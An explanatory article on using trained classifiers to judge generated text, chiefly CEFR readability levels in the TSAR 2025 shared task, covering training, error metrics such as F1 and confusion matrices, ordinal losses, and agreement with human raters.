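# Trained classifiers as judges of generated text: what they measure, how their errors are handled, and where they fail

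## What does a trained judge measure, and why use one?

A trained judge is a classifier that learns from human-labelled examples to assign a label or score to a text. Researchers use trained judges to evaluate language model output for properties that cannot be measured directly from the text, such as difficulty, toxicity, formality or translation quality. *Judge* alone means any automatic evaluator of generated text, and *system* means the model or method whose texts are being evaluated.

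A user might ask a language model for a short story at level A2, the second-lowest of six levels on a widely used scale of language proficiency. A program can count the story's words, but it cannot look up the level. In *From Tarzan to Tolkien*, Malik, Mayhew and colleagues (2024) took 50 plot summaries, drew target levels at random, and had GPT-4 and two smaller open models write the stories. GPT-4 began one story at the lowest level with Tom taking Lily's toy truck. At the second-highest level, the truck became a vermilion replica of a Mack Titan.

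Anyone can tell those two versions apart, but to compare ways of phrasing the request, the researchers needed a number for every story. They got it from a scorer they had trained on texts that people had labelled by level. Neighbouring levels are one point apart on its scale. GPT-4's average squared distance from the target was 3.66 when the request mentioned no level, 0.57 when it named the level, and 0.34 when it also described all six levels. These figures are evidence of how well GPT-4 controls difficulty only to the extent that the scorer measures difficulty. *Can LLMs Control Readability?* (2026) reports a similar experiment on Arabic essays, using five styles of prompt. The loosest mentioned no level, and others included rules for sentence structure or vocabulary.

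### Levels and yes-or-no labels

The six levels come from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), which the Council of Europe introduced in 2001. They run from A1 (beginner) through A2, B1, B2 and C1 to C2 (mastery). Each is defined by short "can-do" statements. For example, a learner at A2 can understand short, simple texts that use the most frequent words. The Council of Europe's *CEFR Companion volume* has since replaced the original statements with a fuller set and added a level below A1. As Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025) explain in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, the framework stresses communication over grammar and applies to any language. Its definitions therefore contain little that one could check by counting.

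The statements also describe people, but an evaluator needs labels for texts. In *CEFR-Based Sentence Difficulty Annotation and Assessment*, Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara (2022) defined a sentence as belonging to a level if a person at that level can readily understand it. Experienced teachers of English applied this rule to 17,000 sentences.

CEFR labels are ordered, so a judge's mistakes can be measured in levels. If a judge labels an A2 text B1, it is one level off, and if it labels the text C1, it is three levels off. Coding the levels as 1 to 6 and averaging these distances assumes that the steps between levels are equal, which the order alone does not guarantee. Toxicity labels are often just yes or no, so the only difference between mistakes is whether the judge passed a toxic comment or flagged a harmless one.

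### Why not ask readers?

Researchers can test the difficulty of a text on real readers, but this takes a lot of work. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), a randomized study at Google, assigned 4,563 people to read original texts, simplified versions or both, and collected 49,582 answers to multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version got 48.2% of the answers right, compared with 44.3% for the original. The study covered 31 texts, with two questions on each. Choosing texts and writing questions took so much manual work that the researchers recruited more participants instead of adding material. They had also tried free-text questions in pilot studies, but many answers were too brief to show whether the reader had understood.

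That comes to about 1,600 answers per text. *Findings of the TSAR 2025 Shared Task on Readability-Controlled Text Simplification* (Alva-Manchego, Stodden and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition that provides our running example of a trained judge. Twenty teams submitted 48 sets of simplified English texts. A complete set held 200 texts, so 48 complete sets would hold 9,600 and require about 15 million answers at the same rate. A rougher test could use far fewer answers, but probably still too many to be practical.

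Hiring teachers to judge the level of a text costs less than running a comprehension study. Barayan, Camacho-Collados and Alva-Manchego (2024), in *Analysing Zero-Shot Readability-Controlled Sentence Simplification*, recruited three evaluators with experience of teaching English to judge the level of 90 generated sentences, and paid $65.99 for a task of about an hour. But teachers have to be paid again for each new system or revised prompt, whereas an existing classifier can score another thousand texts for almost nothing.

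### From construct to score

A *construct* is a property that one wants to know about but can only infer from signs of it, and a *proxy* is whatever one measures in its place. To produce a trained judge's score, someone turns the construct into written criteria, people label texts by those criteria, a classifier learns from the labels, and an evaluator runs it on new texts and averages the results. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a similar scheme from political science in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*. They complain that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from a loose concept straight to an instrument, which leaves it unclear what the instrument measures.

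Part of the construct can be lost at every step, including when the criteria are written. Wallach and colleagues consider text that demeans social groups, which one might define by a list of patterns such as comparing a group to animals. The list in their example omitted common slurs and the habit of calling people with disabilities "inspirational".

The difficulty of a text can mean how well readers understand it, what level an expert would give it, or how smoothly the eye moves through it. In *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, 278 of them second-language readers, on news articles in original and simplified versions. They tested how well 20 scoring methods, from old formulas to GPT-5, predicted where simplification had made reading easier. All did poorly,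 and a simple measure of how unpredictable each word is in its context usually did better. The study left out classifiers that choose among only a few categories, so it doesn't directly test a CEFR judge, but it shows that a method can predict experts' ratings or comprehension scores and still predict reading ease poorly.

When labeling criteria are vague, annotators fill the gaps with their own understanding, and some vagueness is unavoidable on the CEFR scale. Malik and colleagues observe that few people would confuse A1 with C2, but that for many texts, especially short ones, there is no consistent way to decide which of two adjacent levels is right. They add that C2 might describe complex content or masterful writing, which can be easy to read.

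Even a careful expert label of a text's difficulty may be a poor guide to how well readers understand it. Vajjala and Lucic (2019), in *On Understanding the Relation between Expert Annotations of Text Readability*, had over 100 people read texts of different levels and answer three types of comprehension question. The type of question mattered more than the expert's label or the reader's proficiency, and inference questions were hard for everyone, at every level. Vajjala and Lucic point out that most readability models learn from texts that reflect the writer's idea of difficulty.

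The classifier learns whatever features of the text predict the labels, whether or not they are part of the construct it is meant to measure. Barayan and colleagues tested a generated sentence that mentioned "primary hypersomnias" and explained that these make people very sleepy. The teachers rated the sentence B1, but the judge rated it C1. When the researchers deleted the technical term, the judge also rated it B1. The explanation helps a learner understand the term, but this judge's rating did not reflect that.

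In the last step, an evaluator applies the classifier to a new kind of text and reports an average. Wallach and colleagues argue that validity in one context does not carry over to another, so evaluators must check it again in each new context.

### Four ways to score a text

The oldest automatic method is a formula. The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level estimates the US school grade that a text requires:

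grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Tom takes Lily's toy truck" has five words and six syllables, which gives a grade of about 0.5. "Truck toy Lily's takes Tom" gets the same grade because the formula uses neither word order nor meaning. The coefficients of such formulas come from comprehension tests on native speakers, whereas the CEFR describes learners. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan applied comparable Spanish formulas to chatbot tutors instructed to speak at A1, B1 or C1. Average scores fell in the expected order, but the ranges overlapped so much that a single message's score was weak evidence of its level.

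A second method compares the output with a *reference*, a text a person wrote for the same task. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, counts the word sequences that the two share. SARI, made for simplification, also considers the source text, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so synonyms earn some credit. A new story written from a plot summary has no reference, and two good A2 versions of one article may share few phrases. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) notes that researchers often read BLEU and BERTScore as signs of preserved meaning, which is a different construct from difficulty. The 1,066 linguistic features and eight formulas tested in the paper correlated only weakly with people's ratings of how simple a set of rewritten sentences was, with no correlation above about 0.22.

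A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the text with an instruction, for example to name the school grade the text suits. It can respond to content as well as form. A trained classifier is usually a much smaller model with a single task and, unlike a prompted judge, it needs labelled examples to learn from.

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared readability formulas, simple counts, trained classifiers and prompted language models against human judgements from five English datasets. It measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means that a method orders the texts as people do and 0 means no relation. Three ways of prompting Llama 3.3, an open model, reached between 0.43 and 0.73. README++, a trained classifier on the CEFR scale, reached 0.40 to 0.50 and ranked above every formula on average. Prompting was slower and more expensive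 because the model has to generate an answer for every text. The order may be different for single sentences. In preliminary experiments, Barayan and colleagues found that language models predicted CEFR levels less well than a trained classifier. The reason to use a trained judge is therefore more its speed and lower cost than any general advantage in accuracy.

A judge's name doesn't reliably indicate what it measures. Belem and colleagues also tested two classifiers from the same family, one trained to rate "readability" and the other "professionalism", meaning the expertise a text requires. The professionalism model was among the best methods they compared. The readability model scored close to zero on three of the five datasets and had the worst average rank. They tentatively suggest that it had learned to give high scores to clear and correct prose, and nearly all the test texts were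 clear and correct.

### Counting a judge's errors

Suppose that the question about each text is simply whether it meets its target level. Two numbers then describe the judge. *Sensitivity* is the share of texts that have the property which the judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of texts that lack it which the judge rejects. Take 1,000 generated stories, of which 600 truly meet the target, and a judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. It accepts 0.9 × 600 = 540 of the good stories and rejects 0.7 × 400 = 280 of the bad ones, so that 120 bad stories slip through. A *confusion matrix* sets this out, with a row for each true label and a column for each label that the judge can assign:

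| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the target | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Misses the target | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 660 | 340 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 820 stories in 1,000, yet it reports a success rate of 66% where the truth is 60%. The 120 false acceptances outnumber the 60 false rejections, and only the difference shows in the total. In general, if *p* is the true share of good texts, the judge reports

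*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The direction of the error depends on *p*. If 900 of the stories had been good, the same judge would have accepted 810 of them and 30 of the bad ones, giving a rate of 84% instead of 90%. At a true rate of 75%, it would wrongly accept as many stories as it wrongly rejected, so the measured rate would be correct. A later section explains how to recover the true 60% from the measured 66% when the sensitivity and specificity are known.

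For CEFR levels, the matrix has six rows and six columns. Correct labels lie on the diagonal and one-level mistakes lie right beside it, so the matrix shows the size of each error, which an accept-or-reject count does not. In both the six-level and accept-or-reject forms, "true" means according to the human label, so any errors in the human labels carry over into the matrix undetected.

A confusion matrix also averages over every kind of text in the sample. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, examined Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, on 448,000 human-labelled comments from news sites. It was right 92% of the time, but it wrongly flagged comments as toxic more often when they disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When the researchers used Perspective's labels to model how toxicity depends on likes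 and identity disclosure, they found a small negative link between likes and toxicity that was not detectable with the human labels.

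## How is a classifier trained to act as a judge?

Most trained judges begin as a general language model that has learned how people use words by training on large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then adjust the model on human-labelled examples until it reproduces the labels well. The organisers of the TSAR 2025 competition built their CEFR judge this way, and Alva-Manchego and colleagues document most of the steps.

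### The labelled texts

The training texts came from UniversalCEFR, a public collection. According to *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), it holds 505,807 texts from 26 corpora in 13 languages. Some are essays by learners and others are texts for learners to read, so a level can describe either a writer or a reader.

From this collection the organisers assembled three training sets:

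- The document set has 650 English documents from two corpora, one of which comes from Cambridge exams.
- The English set has 13,476 texts. It adds material from two more corpora, including the sentences that teachers labelled for Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara.
- The multilingual set has 56,963 sentences, paragraphs and documents in nine languages, among them Arabic, Hindi and Welsh.

The organisers kept back another 139 documents for *validation*, which guides decisions during training, and 140 for the final test. All 279 came from the same two corpora as the document set, with the levels in about the same proportions. A good test score therefore shows that the judge can label similar documents, but fine-tuned judges often do worse on other kinds.

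The number of texts per level was very uneven. The document set had 152 texts at B1 and only 17 at A1. A1 texts made up only 2% of the English set (323 texts) and 4% of the multilingual set (2,318 texts).

### From a text to a label

The organisers started from ModernBERT, a 2024 *encoder* language model. An encoder reads the whole text at once and learns by guessing words its developers have hidden. Most chatbots use *decoders*, which learn by predicting the next word.

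To make a classifier, researchers add a small output layer, the *classification head*. Matsumura and Arase (2026), in *CEFR Level Assessment across Languages and Text Granularities*, set out a typical design. The encoder turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and averaging these lists gives a single list for the whole text. From that list the head computes six raw scores, or *logits*, one for each level. The *softmax* function then converts the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to 1:

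*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the logits for A2, B1, B2 and C1 are 0, 2.20, 2.08 and 0.69, and those for A1 and C2 are low enough to ignore. The exponentials are about 1, 9, 8 and 2. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.10. The judge assigns the most probable level, B1, but the label alone doesn't show that B2 was nearly as likely.

An untrained head produces meaningless probabilities. Training improves them by reducing a *loss*, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Alva-Manchego and colleagues do not name their loss, but classifiers usually use *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct level. If the human label of the example text is B2, which the model gave a probability of 0.40, the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Raising that probability to 0.90 would reduce the loss to about 0.11.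 The training program repeatedly makes small changes to the model's weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss on a handful of texts.

The TSAR judge processed 48 texts per update and went through each training set ten times, which comes to about 140 updates for the document set and nearly 12,000 for the multilingual set. Training for too long can make a model memorise its examples instead of learning what they have in common, so researchers save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, during training. For each training set, the organisers kept the checkpoint with the highest weighted F1 on the validation documents.

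### What F1 measures

F1 combines two ways of being right about a level. *Recall* is another name for the judge's sensitivity, here to texts at that level. *Precision* is the share of texts given that label which deserve it. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The test set had 33 documents at B1. If a judge labelled 35 documents B1, 31 of them correctly, its precision would be 31/35, its recall 31/33 and its F1 about 0.91. A judge cannot get a high F1 by labelling everything B1, because its precision would be low.

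There are two common ways to average F1 over the levels. *Weighted F1* counts each level in proportion to its number of texts, while *macro-F1* counts every level equally. The choice matters a great deal when some levels are rare.

### Combining three models

The three training sets produced three classifiers, and the organisers tried two ways of combining their predictions. The *majority vote* uses the label that at least two models predict, or the middle level if all three predictions differ. The *confidence-based* method uses the label predicted with the highest probability. If two models predict B1 with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 and the third predicts A2 with 0.90, the majority vote gives B1 and the confidence-based method gives A2.

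The organisers chose the confidence-based combination as their judge. The test results by level were as follows, with the number of test documents in brackets:

| F1 by level | Document set | English set | Multilingual set | Majority vote | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (3) | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A2 (26) | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| B1 (33) | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
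| B2 (32) | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| C1 (25) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| C2 (21) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Weighted F1 (140) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

On these documents, the multilingual model alone did as well as either combination. The validation documents give stronger evidence for the confidence-based method, which scored 0.87 on them, while the three single models scored between 0.80 and 0.84. Each set has only about 140 documents, so a difference of two or three points amounts to just a few documents.

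Choosing by confidence makes sense only if the models' probabilities are comparable. A model is *well calibrated* if, among the texts to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% have the label it chose. If one of the three models is systematically overconfident, its label will be chosen too often when the models disagree. A common remedy is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the logits by a constant before computing probabilities. In the earlier example, dividing by 1.75 would lower the probability of B1 from 0.45 to about 0.38 without changing the label. Alva-Manchego and colleagues do not describe such a step.

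### Three A1 texts

The chosen judge classified none of the three A1 documents in the test set correctly. This barely affected its weighted F1, because A1 made up only 2% of the documents. The macro-F1, which the organisers do not report, works out at about 0.76 instead of 0.89.

Three documents are too few to show how well any of these models recognises A1. The model trained on the document set scored 0.80, which with three A1 documents can only mean that it found two of them and raised no false alarms. The difference between 0.80 and 0.00 therefore comes from two documents. On both, another model must have assigned a different level with higher confidence, and its label replaced the correct one. A judge that scores zero could still recognise many A1 texts, since one that recognised 63% of them would miss all three about 5% of the time. The validation set had only four A1 documents, and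 the chosen judge's F1 of 0.40 on them most likely means that it found one.

Choosing the checkpoint by weighted F1 also did little to protect performance on A1. Only four of the 139 documents were A1, so they had little effect on the score, and a checkpoint could stop recognising A1 and still score highest.

This weakness mattered less in the competition, which asked only for A2 and B1 texts, but it matters a lot to someone who reuses the judge to evaluate A1 texts. If the judge labels most A1 texts A2, a system that writes perfect A1 texts will usually appear to miss its target by a level, and a better prompt may not raise its score at all. A system that aims for A2 but simplifies too far and produces A1 texts may also get credit for hitting its target. Before relying on the judge at A1, an evaluator would need many more labelled A1 texts. About 100 would be enough to estimate the judge's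 sensitivity at that level to within roughly ten percentage points.

When a level has few training examples, the classifier's performance on it also varies unpredictably between training runs. Matsumura and Arase trained an English sentence classifier 12 times from different random starting points and dropped the best and worst runs. With plain cross-entropy, the average F1 was 0.32 for A1, with a standard deviation of 0.26 between runs, and 0.88 for B1, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. The TSAR organisers list a single random starting point, so some of the A1 results in the table may be due to luck.

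Matsumura and Arase reduced the problem by training the model in two stages. They first used *contrastive learning* to train the encoder to give texts of the same level similar internal representations. They then trained the head with *focal loss*, which multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct level. With γ = 2, a text with *p* = 0.9 contributes 1% of its normal loss, and one with *p* = 0.3 contributes 49%. They also weighted the levels by how often they occur. The average F1 for A1 rose to 0.78 and its standard deviation fell to 0.02, with little change at the middle levels. The 2022 method of Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara had already achieved most of that gain, reaching 0.76 in the same comparison.

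### Taking the order of levels into account

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct level, so it ignores how far away the wrong levels are. Suppose again that the text from the earlier example is really B2. The model gave B2 a probability of 0.40 and B1, one level away, 0.45. If it had given that 0.45 to A1 instead, three levels away, the loss would still have been 0.92. *Unimodal probability distributions for deep ordinal classification* (2017) illustrates the same problem with a photograph of an adult woman and three different distributions of probability over age groups. All three have the same cross-entropy because they give "adult" the same probability.

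The loss does not reward a classifier for learning the order of the levels, but the classifier can still learn it from the texts, because A2 texts resemble B1 texts more than they resemble C1 texts. Nearly all of the TSAR judge's errors on the test documents were one level off.

The simplest way to use the order is to change how one reads the probabilities. With the levels numbered from 1 to 6, the *expected level* of the example text is

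0.05 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.40 × 4 + 0.10 × 5 = 3.55

This is slightly closer to B2 than to B1, although B1 is the most probable label. If the judge assigned these same probabilities to each of 100 texts from a system, the most probable labels would average 3.00 and the expected levels 3.55. If the judge is well calibrated, 3.55 is the better estimate of the average level. Calculating the expected level needs no retraining, but like any average of levels, it treats the steps between levels as equal.

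*Regression* builds the same idea into the training. The model produces one number instead of six probabilities, and the loss is the squared difference between that number and the correct level. If a text is equally likely to be B1 (level 3) or B2 (level 4), the prediction with the lowest expected loss is 3.5. Researchers who need a label round the result to the nearest level.

*Ordinal losses* keep the probabilities but make distant mistakes cost more. Kasa, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Ordinality in Text Classification*, compare several of them. One is the *ordinal log loss*, which adds up a penalty for every wrong level *k*, given the correct level *y*:

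loss = −Σ |*k* − *y*|^α × ln(1 − *p*ₖ)

With α = 1, the loss on the B2 text is about 0.81 if the 0.45 falls on B1 and about 2.00 if it falls on A1. Another approach, *soft labels*, changes the target from 100% B2 to a distribution over levels. This might be 76% B2, 10% B1 and 10% C1, with the rest spread over more distant levels. A third approach bases the loss on the *earth mover's distance*, which depends on how much probability would have to move, and how far, to put all of it on the correct level.

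In experiments on three English datasets, Kasa and colleagues found that cross-entropy generally gave the best F1, while ordinal log loss gave the smallest errors, measured by distance from the correct label. They propose a weighted mixture of the two as a compromise. *A Large and Balanced Corpus for Fine-grained Arabic Readability Assessment* (Elmadani, Habash and Taha-Thomure, 2025) reports a sharper trade-off on a scale of 19 levels. The last column of its results below is *quadratic weighted kappa*, a measure of agreement that penalises mistakes by the square of their distance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

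| Training loss | Exact accuracy | Average distance in levels | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 53.3% | 1.15 | 0.795 |
| Ordinal log loss | 40.9% | 1.18 | 0.814 |
| Regression | 28.5% | 1.33 | 0.804 |

Compared with cross-entropy, ordinal log loss and regression gained at most two points of kappa and lost between 12 and 25 points of exact accuracy. Cross-entropy also had the smallest average distance between predicted and correct levels. Kappa penalises large mistakes most, so ordinal log loss probably prevented some of these but caused many more small ones. Regression probably does worse with 19 narrow levels than it would with six. *Hierarchical Ranking Neural Network for Long Document Readability Assessment* (2025) also reports that an ordinal method had a better kappa overall but a lower weighted F1. A third method, which learned from comparisons between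 pairs of texts, did better than either.

Combining models involves a similar choice. When Elmadani and colleagues averaged the levels predicted by six models, they got 44.6% exact accuracy and a kappa of 0.812 on their development set. Taking the most common prediction gave 54.2% and 0.781. Cross-entropy and voting are therefore better for checking whether each text hits its target, while averaging and ordinal losses suit an evaluator who mainly wants to avoid large errors.

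### Is a trained judge more accurate than a prompted one?

In 2024, a trained classifier seemed clearly better than general language models at assigning CEFR levels to single English sentences. In preliminary experiments by Barayan and colleagues, the classifier by Arase, Uchida and Kajiwara had an average F1 of 0.87 on sentences labelled by teachers. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.60, and two small open models, OpenChat-3.5 and Llama 3 8B, had 0.42 and 0.24. GPT-4 was weakest at C2, where its F1 was 0.18 and the classifier's was 0.93.

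However, that classifier was trained on other sentences from the same corpus, labeled in the same annotation project. README++, a classifier trained on different data, scored only 0.55, slightly below GPT-4. So a large part of the first classifier's advantage came from fitting how these particular teachers applied the scale. That helps an evaluator who wants to reproduce their labels, but it does not show that training makes a classifier better at judging difficulty in general.

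Kogan, Schumacher and colleagues (2025), in *Ace-CEFR*, gave the prompted model some of the same information. They collected 890 short conversational passages, averaging 12 words, and had experts rate the level at which a learner could be expected to produce each one. Averaging the experts' ratings gave labels between the levels, such as 2.75 for "I have lived here since I was 4." Half the passages served for training and half for testing. The results, as average squared errors on the scale from 1 to 6, were:

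- 1.45 for PaLM 2-L, a large Google model, with instructions alone
- 0.48 for the same model with examples from the training half, separate prompts for words and phrases, and an average over three runs
- 0.44 for a small BERT encoder trained on the 445 training passages
- 0.37 for the same encoder after additional training on 10,000 texts that PaLM 2-L had labelled

Examples therefore closed most of the gap. The encoder was also about 100 times faster when both ran on Google's servers, taking roughly 10 milliseconds per passage compared with one second. A human expert who had not helped with the labelling had an error of 0.75, and Kogan and colleagues conclude that their models measure difficulty more accurately than experts. But the comparison favours the models, because after training the researchers had experts re-examine the labels behind each model's 20 worst predictions, and they describe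 no such check for the human's worst ratings.

Other studies compare methods on the same model, which separates the effect of training from that of size. Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling (2025), in *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models*, used Llama 3 8B to grade German texts, most of them by learners. With a simple English prompt, the model gave the exact level for 23.3% of the test texts and labelled all 25 A2 texts as B1. A German prompt with one example per level raised the figure to 59.3%. *Probing*, which trains a small classifier on the model's internal numbers without changing the model, reached 65.8%, though on a different split of the data. Fine-tuning reached 76.7%.

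Ahlers and colleagues also had too few A1 texts, so they added 122 written by another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These made up two thirds of the A1 texts. The fine-tuned model had its highest F1, 0.86, at A1, but it may have learned in part to recognise Claude's writing, so the score may not show how well it would recognise real A1 texts.

Model size seems to matter little after training on labels. In *A Benchmark Study of Multi-Granular CEFR Level Assessment* (2026), Matsumura and Arase fine-tuned 13 models on English texts. On single sentences, the six encoders had a macro-F1 of 0.54 to 0.57, and three decoders with 7 to 8 billion parameters had 0.56 to 0.59. On whole documents, a small encoder had the best result, 0.90, but the test set had only 93 documents. Training on sentences and documents together made most models worse. But the TSAR organisers' English set, which also mixes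 the two, improved the weighted F1, though not the score for A1.

The prompted models in all these comparisons date from 2023 or 2024. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the gap may have narrowed or closed for evaluators who can afford them and supply examples.

On some tasks, a small trained judge can already match much larger prompted models. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder with 210 million parameters to decide whether an answer agrees with a reference answer. It was about as accurate as Qwen-3 14B and Gemma-3 12B, open models roughly 60 to 70 times larger. Checking an answer against a reference is much more clear-cut than grading difficulty, so the result may not carry over to CEFR levels. A prompted model, Nemotron-Super, produced the roughly one million training labels. People agreed with its labels 97.5% of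 the time in a check of 3,212 annotations. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also scored the judges against Nemotron-Super's labels, which gave an advantage to the encoder trained to imitate them.

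## How closely do judges agree with people on generated text?

The TSAR judge reached a weighted F1 of 0.89 on human-written documents, but evaluators use it on text from language models, where its accuracy may be quite different. People who write for beginners tend to use short sentences, common words and simple ideas together, so a classifier that relied mainly on sentence length would still label most of their texts correctly. A language model asked for an A2 text might write short sentences about a difficult idea. Such a classifier would label that text A2, and testing it on more human-written documents would not reveal the mistake.

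To check a judge properly, people must therefore label the generated texts without knowing the target level or the judge's label. Evaluators can then measure agreement on each text, which matters if they use the judge to filter or select single texts. For a leaderboard, they can average the scores for each system and see whether the judge ranks the systems as people do.

A judge's agreement with people on single texts can differ widely from its agreement with them on how systems rank. Random errors mostly cancel in an average, so a judge that is mediocre on single texts can still rank systems well. Over 400 texts, the random error in the average is about a twentieth of the typical error on one text, because the square root of 400 is 20. Errors that favour one system don't cancel this way, so a judge that is right about most texts can still rank two systems wrongly.

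### Checking the TSAR judge against teachers

The TSAR organisers did compare their judge with people, though not on machine output. Teachers of English rewrote passages from a British Council website, originally at B2 or C1, once for A2 and once for B1. Because the teachers worked on different passages, the organisers could not compute agreement between them. As a substitute, Alva-Manchego and colleagues compared the level each teacher had aimed for with the level the judge assigned:

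| | Same level | Within one level | RMSE | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 (trial data) | 63% | 100% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Teacher 2 (test data) | 65% | 100% | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Teacher 3 (test data) | 61% | 100% | 0.62 | 0.43 |

RMSE, the root mean squared error, is the square root of the average squared distance in levels. Every miss here was exactly one level, so the RMSE is the square root of the share of misses and adds no information to the first column. For the first teacher, it is √0.37, or 0.61.

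The organisers describe an RMSE of 0.6 as moderate agreement and consider it normal for such a subjective scale. The judge did only slightly better than one that labelled every text B1, which would have matched half of the targets, come within one level of all of them, and had an RMSE of 0.71. The judge also did much worse on the rewritten passages than on the held-out documents, where it mislabelled about one text in ten. The passages differ from those documents in source and length, so several things could explain the drop.

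The rank correlation shows what kind of misses occurred. If the judge labels an A2 text A1, the text still ranks below the B1 texts, but if the judge labels it B1, the two groups mix. The second teacher's correlation of 0.37 means that many misses mixed the two groups. The first teacher had almost the same share of misses but a correlation of 0.68, so more of those misses left the order intact. The samples were small, and their exact size is unclear because the organisers describe 80 test passages divided between two teachers but list 20 for one and 80 for the other.

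A bigger problem is that the comparison is circular. The organisers used the judge to assess how reliable the teachers' texts were, which assumes that the judge is accurate. Using the same figures to assess the judge assumes that the teachers hit their targets. Suppose the judge's label matches the target for 64% of texts. The teachers might always have hit the target and the judge been wrong about 36% of the texts, or the judge might always have been right and the teachers missed 36% of the time. Or each might have been right 80% of the time, independently of the other, which would also give about 64% agreement, or slightly more because two errors can cancel. The figures are consistent with all three explanations. A second teacher who labelled the same texts without knowing the targets would have helped to tell them apart.

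According to the judge, 17 of the competition's 48 submissions kept closer to their target levels than any of the three teachers did, and three had an RMSE of zero. Either those systems write to a CEFR level more reliably than teachers do, or the judge's boundaries between levels differ from the teachers'. Some teams had also used the judge to choose which texts to submit, which a later section discusses. Expert labels on a sample of the submissions could have shown which explanation was right, but the organisers lacked the time and money to collect them.

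### Evidence from style transfer

Research on *style transfer* offers direct comparisons between classifiers' and people's judgments of machine output. A style-transfer system rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as its sentiment, formality or toxicity, while keeping the rest of the content. Researchers commonly train a classifier on texts with and without the attribute and report the share of outputs it assigns to the target style.

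Li, Jia and colleagues (2018), in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate*, tested seven systems this way on three datasets. On the Yelp and Amazon datasets, the systems had to turn positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. On the third, they had to make image captions romantic or humorous. The researchers also paid crowdworkers to rate 400 examples per dataset on criteria that included how well each output matched the target attribute, scored from 1 to 5. The first three systems in the table are earlier methods, and the other four are the paper's own.

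| System | Yelp: people | Yelp: classifier | Amazon: people | Amazon: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAligned | 3.5 | 73.7% | 2.9 | 74.1% |
| StyleEmbedding | 2.1 | 8.7% | 2.8 | 43.3% |
| MultiDecoder | 3.0 | 47.6% | 2.8 | 68.3% |
| RetrieveOnly | 4.2 | 95.4% | 3.1 | 70.3% |
| TemplateBased | 3.9 | 81.7% | 3.1 | 68.7% |
| DeleteOnly | 3.9 | 85.7% | 3.2 | 45.6% |
| DeleteAndRetrieve | 4.0 | 88.7% | 3.4 | 48.0% |

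The classifier ranked the systems almost exactly as people did on Yelp and on the captions, with rank correlations of 0.991 and 0.982. On Amazon the correlation was −0.036, essentially zero. CrossAligned had the highest classifier score there, though people rated it below all four newer systems. The system that people liked best came fifth in the classifier's ranking.

The Amazon classifier was trained on about 555,000 reviews and the captions classifier on only 12,000 captions, so a shortage of training data cannot explain the failure. Li and colleagues read the outputs and noticed that some kinds of product attract mostly positive reviews and others mostly negative ones. A classifier can therefore predict the sentiment of a real review partly from the product. But the systems also wrote reviews that broke this pattern, such as negative reviews of products that people usually praise, and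 the classifier was unreliable on them.

The exact figure is weak evidence for two reasons. People's average ratings on Amazon ranged only from 2.8 to 3.4, so there was less difference between systems to detect. With only seven systems, a correlation near zero is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.75. Li and colleagues concluded that such classifiers are useful during development but cannot replace human evaluation.

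In *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*, Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) scored rewritten text using the classifier's probabilities, not just its labels. Suppose the classifier gives a negative review a 0.10 probability of being positive, and the rewritten version 0.45. Simply counting labels would treat the rewrite as a failure because the classifier still labels it negative. Mir and colleagues measured the earth mover's distance between the two sets of probabilities, which gives the rewrite a score of 0.35. The score is negative if the probability moves the wrong way.

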